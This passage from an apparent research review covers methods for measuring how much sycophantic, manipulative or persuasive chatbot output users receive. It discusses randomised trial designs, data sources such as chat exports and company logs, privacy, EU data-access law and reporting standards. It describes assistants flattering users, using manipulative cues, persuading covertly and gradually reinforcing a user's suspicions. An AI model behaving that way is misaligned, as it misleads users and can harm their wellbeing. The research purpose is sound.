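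When the policy is stable, researchers can find the effect of assignment by comparing the groups, without explaining why conversations within a group differed. If the therapist calms the rude chatbot and the troll provokes it, the average effect of the rude policy includes both conversations, weighted by how many people of each kind joined the study.

The effect of the delivered dose is a separate quantity. To estimate it, researchers might compare participants who received many affirming replies with participants who received few. But this comparison is again observational, since those who received many may have complained more, stayed longer or been more certain at the start.

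They could instead use the random assignment as an instrument, which means using only the part of the difference in dose that the assignment caused:

effect per affirming reply = difference in average outcome between groups ÷ difference in average number of affirming replies

If the agreeable policy delivers 20 affirming replies on average, the neutral policy delivers 8, and certainty differs by 3 points, the estimate is 3 ÷ 12, or 0.25 points per reply.

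This calculation assumes that the policy affects certainty only through the number of affirming replies. If the agreeable assistant is also warmer, and its warmth accounts for 1.2 of the 3 points, the correct figure is 1.8 ÷ 12, or 0.15. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues could have this problem, because a second model edited the neutral assistant's replies but not the sycophantic assistant's, and the editing may have changed other features of the replies besides validation.

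An instruction to the model can also hide the effect of a dose if it influences the outcome by other routes. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, an instruction to use manipulative cues more than tripled their frequency without significantly changing the effect on policy views. Dividing the difference in that effect by the difference in cue frequency would suggest that the cues had little effect. However, the instruction may also have displaced factual arguments, and losing those could have cancelled out an effect of the cues.

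The method suits the covert persuasion experiment by Velez and colleagues better, because instructions about basic income should make little difference to a conversation that never mentions it. But if mentions too hedged to count as attempts influenced anyone, the calculation included their influence in the effect of the attempts.

Using assignment as an instrument also requires that it not raise the dose for some users and lower it for others. Some users of an agreeable assistant might feel satisfied after three messages and leave, receiving fewer affirming replies than they would have in a long conversation with the neutral one. When the assumptions hold, the result applies only to people whose conversations the assignment changed, so researchers learn almost nothing about the effect of rudeness from the therapist who steers every chatbot back to politeness.

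### Randomising closer to the conversation

Researchers can weaken these assumptions by randomising several parts of the policy separately. If they assign agreement, warmth and length independently, they have an instrument for each and can estimate the three effects together. The instructions may still change other features, but researchers no longer have to attribute the effects of warmth and length to agreement.

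Fresh and Shin also propose randomising individual messages. Each time the sister describes something her brother did, software could choose at random between a reply that takes her side and one that doesn't. Her personality would influence how often she describes such things, but not which reply she gets each time. This design also produces combinations that rarely occur otherwise, such as an uncivil reply after a long civil exchange.

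The result is the effect of one reply at the moments when researchers intervened, including whatever that reply led to. If the sister responds to "you were right" by listing three more grievances, the rest of the conversation is part of the effect. To study the total dose, a trial could assign users different probabilities of an affirming reply, such as 20%, 50% or 80%. Users would still affect the number of replies by how long they talked, but they wouldn't affect the assigned probability.

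Researchers could go further and limit both sides to a fixed menu of messages, so that the same exchange happened many times. Fresh and Shin acknowledge that most people might then no longer call it a conversation.

### Policy or content as the dose

One position is that the dose should be the policy. A developer chooses between policies, not transcripts, and needs to know what will happen if millions of people get one model instead of another. A trial can show this even if nobody understands the mechanism. VanderWeele and Hernan make a similar case for averaging over surgeons. A patient who can't choose the surgeon needs to know the average result of surgery, and no health service could have its best surgeon perform every operation. On this view, the variation that users introduce is part of the product, and an estimate that removed it would describe something no company could release.

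The drawback is that a policy's effect is specific to one model and one group of users. The instruction "Be supportive" may produce 12 affirming replies an hour from one model and 30 from its successor, and the number may also differ between teenagers and adults using the same model. Two policies may also have the same average effect for different reasons. One might make the model agree less but give poor advice, and a developer who knew only the averages wouldn't know which behavior to fix.

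The other position is that the dose should be the content people received. Theories about assistants are mostly about content, such as the idea that hearing "you were right" makes people less willing to apologise. Researchers can count affirming replies from any company's model, so a finding about them is more likely to stay useful after the next update. Unlike a policy label, a content measure can also show that a trial failed to deliver what it assigned.

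The same number of affirming replies may have different effects depending on their warmth, their timing and what the user said before them. Users also influence how many affirming replies they receive. To treat content as the cause, researchers have to make assumptions that a transcript can't confirm. Fresh and Shin think researchers shouldn't give up on such questions, but should decide which effect they want to estimate before designing the study.

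A single trial can serve both positions if its report keeps them separate. The report would give the effect of assignment, which rests on the randomisation, and describe the distribution of delivered doses in each group. Alongside any estimate of the effect per reply, it would list the other differences between the groups' replies, such as warmth and length, so that readers could judge how much of the effect might be due to those differences.

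## Who can measure which definition?

Researchers need the text of conversations to describe the doses that a trial delivered, or to count anything beyond minutes and messages in ordinary use. AI companies hold that text but seldom know whether a user later became lonelier, changed her mind or stopped calling her brother. Outside researchers can ask people about these changes but see little of the text. The definitions of dose that a study can use therefore depend heavily on who runs it.

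### Six sources of data

| Source | Time | Text | Other assistants | Voice | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys | As people recall it | No | Yes | If asked | Yes |
| Exports that users donate | Time of each message | Yes | Only if donated too | Usually as transcripts | With a survey |
| Browser extensions | Yes | If built to record it | Those opened in that browser | Little phone use | With a survey |
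| Public chat collections | Time of each message | Yes | No | Rarely | No |
| Research chat interfaces | Yes | Yes | No | If built in | With a survey |
| Company logs | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Seldom |

Of the six, only surveys can easily include people who never use AI. Parikh and colleagues compare research based on platform data to a study of smoking that includes only people who buy cigarettes. Surveys can also ask about every assistant a person uses, but people misjudge how long they spend using them, and few could say how often an assistant agreed with them.

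An export is a file of a person's chat history. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, collected exports from 300 people by asking them to use Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. The files contained every prompt and reply, with the time and the model used, so a researcher could see when a user moved to a new model. An export doesn't show how long the user spent reading, and it omits chats the user had deleted. It also covers only one company's assistant. This is a serious gap because three-quarters of the ChatGPT users whose records Sehgal and colleagues analysed regularly used another assistant as well.

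A browser extension can collect data while people use an assistant, but it works only for those who use a supported browser and are willing to install software that monitors them. The extension in the deactivation experiment also missed other assistants that people used on a phone.

Public collections require no recruitment, and anyone can repeat an analysis of them. The largest that Karnam and colleagues discuss is WildChat, which comes from a free-standing chatbot service built on OpenAI's models. It has 4.7 million conversations from 2.6 million users, but nearly 95% of those users had only one. Only 837 people, about one in 3,000, had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, the minimum that Karnam and colleagues required of donors in their own study. A random 300 of those heavy WildChat users averaged 2.6 exchanges per conversation, compared with 6.0 for the donors. WildChat's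 users know their conversations will be shared, which may make them more guarded, and they may save long conversations for their usual assistant. WildChat is useful for testing a classifier but poorly suited to measuring a person's dose over months.

With a research chat interface, like the one in the covert persuasion experiment by Velez and colleagues, researchers write the AI's instructions, record every word, and can ask participants about their mood just before a chat. Participants can still take their most private problems to another assistant without the researchers knowing.

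Any data source that excludes voice conversations will probably understate emotional use. In a preliminary analysis of 398,707 ChatGPT conversations, Phang and colleagues found that most of their emotional labels appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text.

### Who agrees to share

The first Character.AI study let participants upload their chats at the end of a survey. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), an early version of the study, reports that 244 people did so, and the later version reports 237. The table compares the early version's figure with the response in two other studies.

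| What people could share | People who could share it | People who did |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT history (Sehgal and colleagues) | 2,884 | 767 (27%) |
| Character.AI chats (*The Rise of AI Companions*) | 1,131 | 244 (22%) |
| ChatGPT usage totals, without text (Zhao and colleagues) | 442 | 326 (74%) |

People seem much more willing to share totals than text, though the 442 had already spent weeks in a paid study with the researchers' extension installed. The others in the first two rows may not all have objected to sharing, as some may have given up because exporting a history takes effort. *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), a Swiss study of willingness to donate chatbot data, avoided this ambiguity by recording whether each person chose to donate or decline.

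Donors may also differ from other users. In the Character.AI study, people were more likely to share their chats if they were single, had used chatbots for longer or were more comfortable confiding in them. They were less likely to share if they used chatbots intensively or had higher well-being. An average dose from these donors would over-represent unhappy people who confide in chatbots and under-represent the heaviest users. The researchers could detect and adjust for this because the people who kept their chats private had also answered the survey.

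Sehgal and colleagues could make only part of that comparison. They later asked the 767 ChatGPT donors for their records from Prolific, the site where they had been recruited, and 425 agreed. Those who agreed had used ChatGPT about as much as those who didn't (medians of 0.252 and 0.259 conversations a day, respectively). This suggests that agreeing to share Prolific records had little to do with how much people used ChatGPT. The researchers couldn't check whether the same was true of donating ChatGPT logs, because they had no logs from the 2,117 eligible people who never donated.

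Karnam and colleagues paid donors $5 for conversations, $2 for a survey and up to $5 more for other files. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) recruited students and others through campus flyers, and paid $10 for an export and $2 for each friend referred. It deliberately collected no demographic information, which helps to protect donors but means nobody can check how their use varied with age or income.

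### The people in the conversation

If the sister donates her history, she also hands over an account of her brother's behaviour, perhaps including his name and debts, though she can consent only for herself.

Researchers don't always need a person's consent to use their data. Under the GDPR, consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data, and researchers may not have to notify the person if that would take disproportionate effort. In the US, an ethics board can waive consent when the risk is minimal and the study would otherwise be impracticable. The GDPR still treats data as personal if someone could identify the person from it, so researchers have to protect it.

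Karnam and colleagues obtained consent from their donors and approval from their ethics board, kept the data on secure servers and promised to delete it within three years of the project's end. These measures also protect the brother, although he had no say in them.

The Character.AI study let participants remove sensitive passages before uploading their chats. But if a sister deletes every message about her brother, she also deletes the 12 replies that blamed him, and her measured dose falls to zero. Replacing his name with a neutral label such as "brother" would protect his privacy and preserve the count.

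### One transcript at a time

Companies have all the text, but their privacy rules can limit how they use it. Sharma and colleagues write that such restrictions meant they had to analyze each transcript separately in their study of 1.5 million Claude conversations. They could estimate how common a feature was across conversations, but not how much of it any one person received.

Their classifier detected severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140. These could have come from 1,140 people with one such conversation each or from 57 people with 20 each. The published percentage would be the same in both cases, but the 57 people would each have received a far larger dose.

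Rating transcripts separately can also miss a dose that builds up slowly. If a man discusses his suspicions about a neighbour in ten separate chats, and the assistant supports him a little more firmly each time, a classifier might rate every chat as mild. Sharma and colleagues argue that instances of disempowerment may seem harmless on their own but compound when repeated, though they can't test this with their data.

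Researchers can protect privacy and still compute totals for each person. Phang and colleagues linked ChatGPT conversations to internal user identifiers, used software to label them, and stored the labels without the text. They could then see that emotional conversations were concentrated among a few users. However, a record that one account had 30 conversations with signs of loneliness is sensitive even if nobody keeps the conversations.

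### Joining text and outcomes

A company can survey its own users and link their answers to labels from their conversations, as OpenAI did with 4,076 responses. That survey asked mainly what people thought of ChatGPT, and it appeared only on the website, although Advanced Voice Mode had started on phones. Repeating a loneliness questionnaire every month, in the app as well as on the website, would reveal more about the effects on users.

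*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) describes Ash, a company's chatbot app for mental well-being that routinely collects outcomes. New users could agree to research use of their data when they signed up, and could answer a short questionnaire every two weeks. The four-week study included only people who completed both the first and the last questionnaire, so it would miss anyone who left because the chatbot made them feel worse.

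Outside researchers can combine donated chat histories with a questionnaire. Sehgal and colleagues had 187,093 conversations for their depression study, but their questionnaire covered only the previous two weeks. About 4% of the conversations (7,711) fell within that period, and 128 of the 766 donors had none. A long history may therefore still contain too little data for the period being studied. The questionnaire also came after most of the conversations, so researchers can't use it to tell how people's symptoms changed. To track changes, they could recruit people first, measure their symptoms several times and collect their chat histories at the end.

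Researchers could also analyse chats on the participant's own device. The Character.AI study used an extension that exported and redacted chats locally before participants uploaded them. A more private version would also run the classifier on the device and upload only the results, such as "15 opportunities to agree, 12 agreements", so the sister's account of the quarrel would stay on her laptop.

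A model small enough for a laptop may make more errors than a large one, and researchers couldn't relabel the conversations if they later improved their rule. They would also need some participants to share transcripts so that people could check the labels. If only participants with unremarkable chats agreed, the check would make the classifier look more accurate than it is.

A company could instead label the conversations while an outside team measures the outcomes. The team would recruit users and obtain their consent, and the company would return each person's weekly counts, identified only by a code. The researchers could then compare the counts with loneliness scores without reading anyone's chats or showing the company the scores. Because the company has a stake in the results, both sides should agree on the classifier and publish its prompt before they see any data. An independent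 reader would also have to check a sample of the classifier's labels.

### Rights of access in late 2026

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a route to data from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The additional obligations don't apply until January 2027, so as of early December 2026 researchers can't yet use this route to demand ChatGPT data.

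*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains the two kinds of data access in Article 40 of the DSA. Under Article 40(4), researchers approved by a national regulator can request data to study systemic risks or a company's measures against them. The Commission's list of such risks includes negative effects on minors and on users' mental well-being, so a study of chatbots and loneliness could plausibly qualify. Article 40(12) doesn't require this approval, but it covers only publicly accessible data, which excludes private chats.

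Neither right clearly covers ordinary conversations. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, writes that the designation covers ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its chat function. If so, neither right would cover a quarrel that the sister discusses without a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine consider the question open. They note that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. But they point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging.

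Even a favourable answer wouldn't entitle researchers to read private conversations, because regulators would still have to weigh users' privacy. Researchers might have a better chance of getting counts that OpenAI produces with an agreed classifier than of getting transcripts.

The law has no separate category for AI assistants. Bruns's conference notes, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), list Google and Bing as the other designated search engines. Researchers can already use these designations to study some AI output. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the organisation AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites.

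Access that companies offer voluntarily is narrower. Outside researchers who use Anthropic's Insights system depend on the company to run the analysis and release the results. OpenAI publishes topic totals and has worked with MIT on a trial. None of these arrangements gives independent researchers a general right to link their participants' outcomes to company logs.

For now, users have the most dependable legal basis for obtaining their own histories. Article 15 lets them request these histories and pass them on. The 149 donors in Karnam and colleagues' study who lived in the United States were also able to get theirs through ChatGPT's export.

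### The best source for each definition

| Definition | Best source | Unit | Main error | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Usage logs | Minutes or messages per week | Idle time, and use of other assistants | Companies, or researchers whose participants share usage data |
| Topic | Exports or company logs | Messages on each topic per month | Mixed conversations reduced to one label | Companies, or researchers with donors |
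| Emotional state | A question just before the chat | One rating per conversation | Feelings that leave no trace in text, and answers that the question itself changes | Researchers with willing participants, or companies that survey users |
| Agreement | Full transcripts | Agreements and opportunities to agree per month | Unclear opportunities, and doubt about whether the user was right | Companies, researchers with donors, or those who run a chat interface |
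| Persuasion attempts | A research interface with a topic chosen in advance | Attempts or factual claims per month | Missed attempts, and explanations mistaken for arguments | Researchers who run the interface, or companies |
| Role | Repeated surveys | A category or rating at the start, not an amount | Forced choices, and roles that change with use | Anyone who can survey users |

No single data source is best for all six definitions. An outside team could compare the definitions by surveying participants every month, asking about their mood before a sample of chats, and collecting their chat exports at the end. The team would still miss the use of any assistant whose history participants didn't donate.

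### What a study should report

Sehgal and colleagues' study of Prolific workers includes much of what readers need to judge a classifier. The researchers publish the full prompt, name the model and its settings, and report agreement with a human reader on 100 submissions (kappa of 0.76 for whether AI had helped). They also checked by hand all 73 cases where the classifier applied one rare label, that a study's instructions visibly prohibited AI, and confirmed 61. They state that this check can't show how many cases the classifier missed.

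Any study that claims to measure a dose should report:

- the assistant's model and version, with the dates of any change
- whether memory was on, and whether users had set custom instructions
- the unit, with the written rule for counting it
- the period that the dose covers, and when the outcome was measured
- the denominator, such as all replies or only those where the assistant could have agreed
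- the classifier's model, settings and full prompt
- the classifier's error rates, including missed cases, for each main group of users
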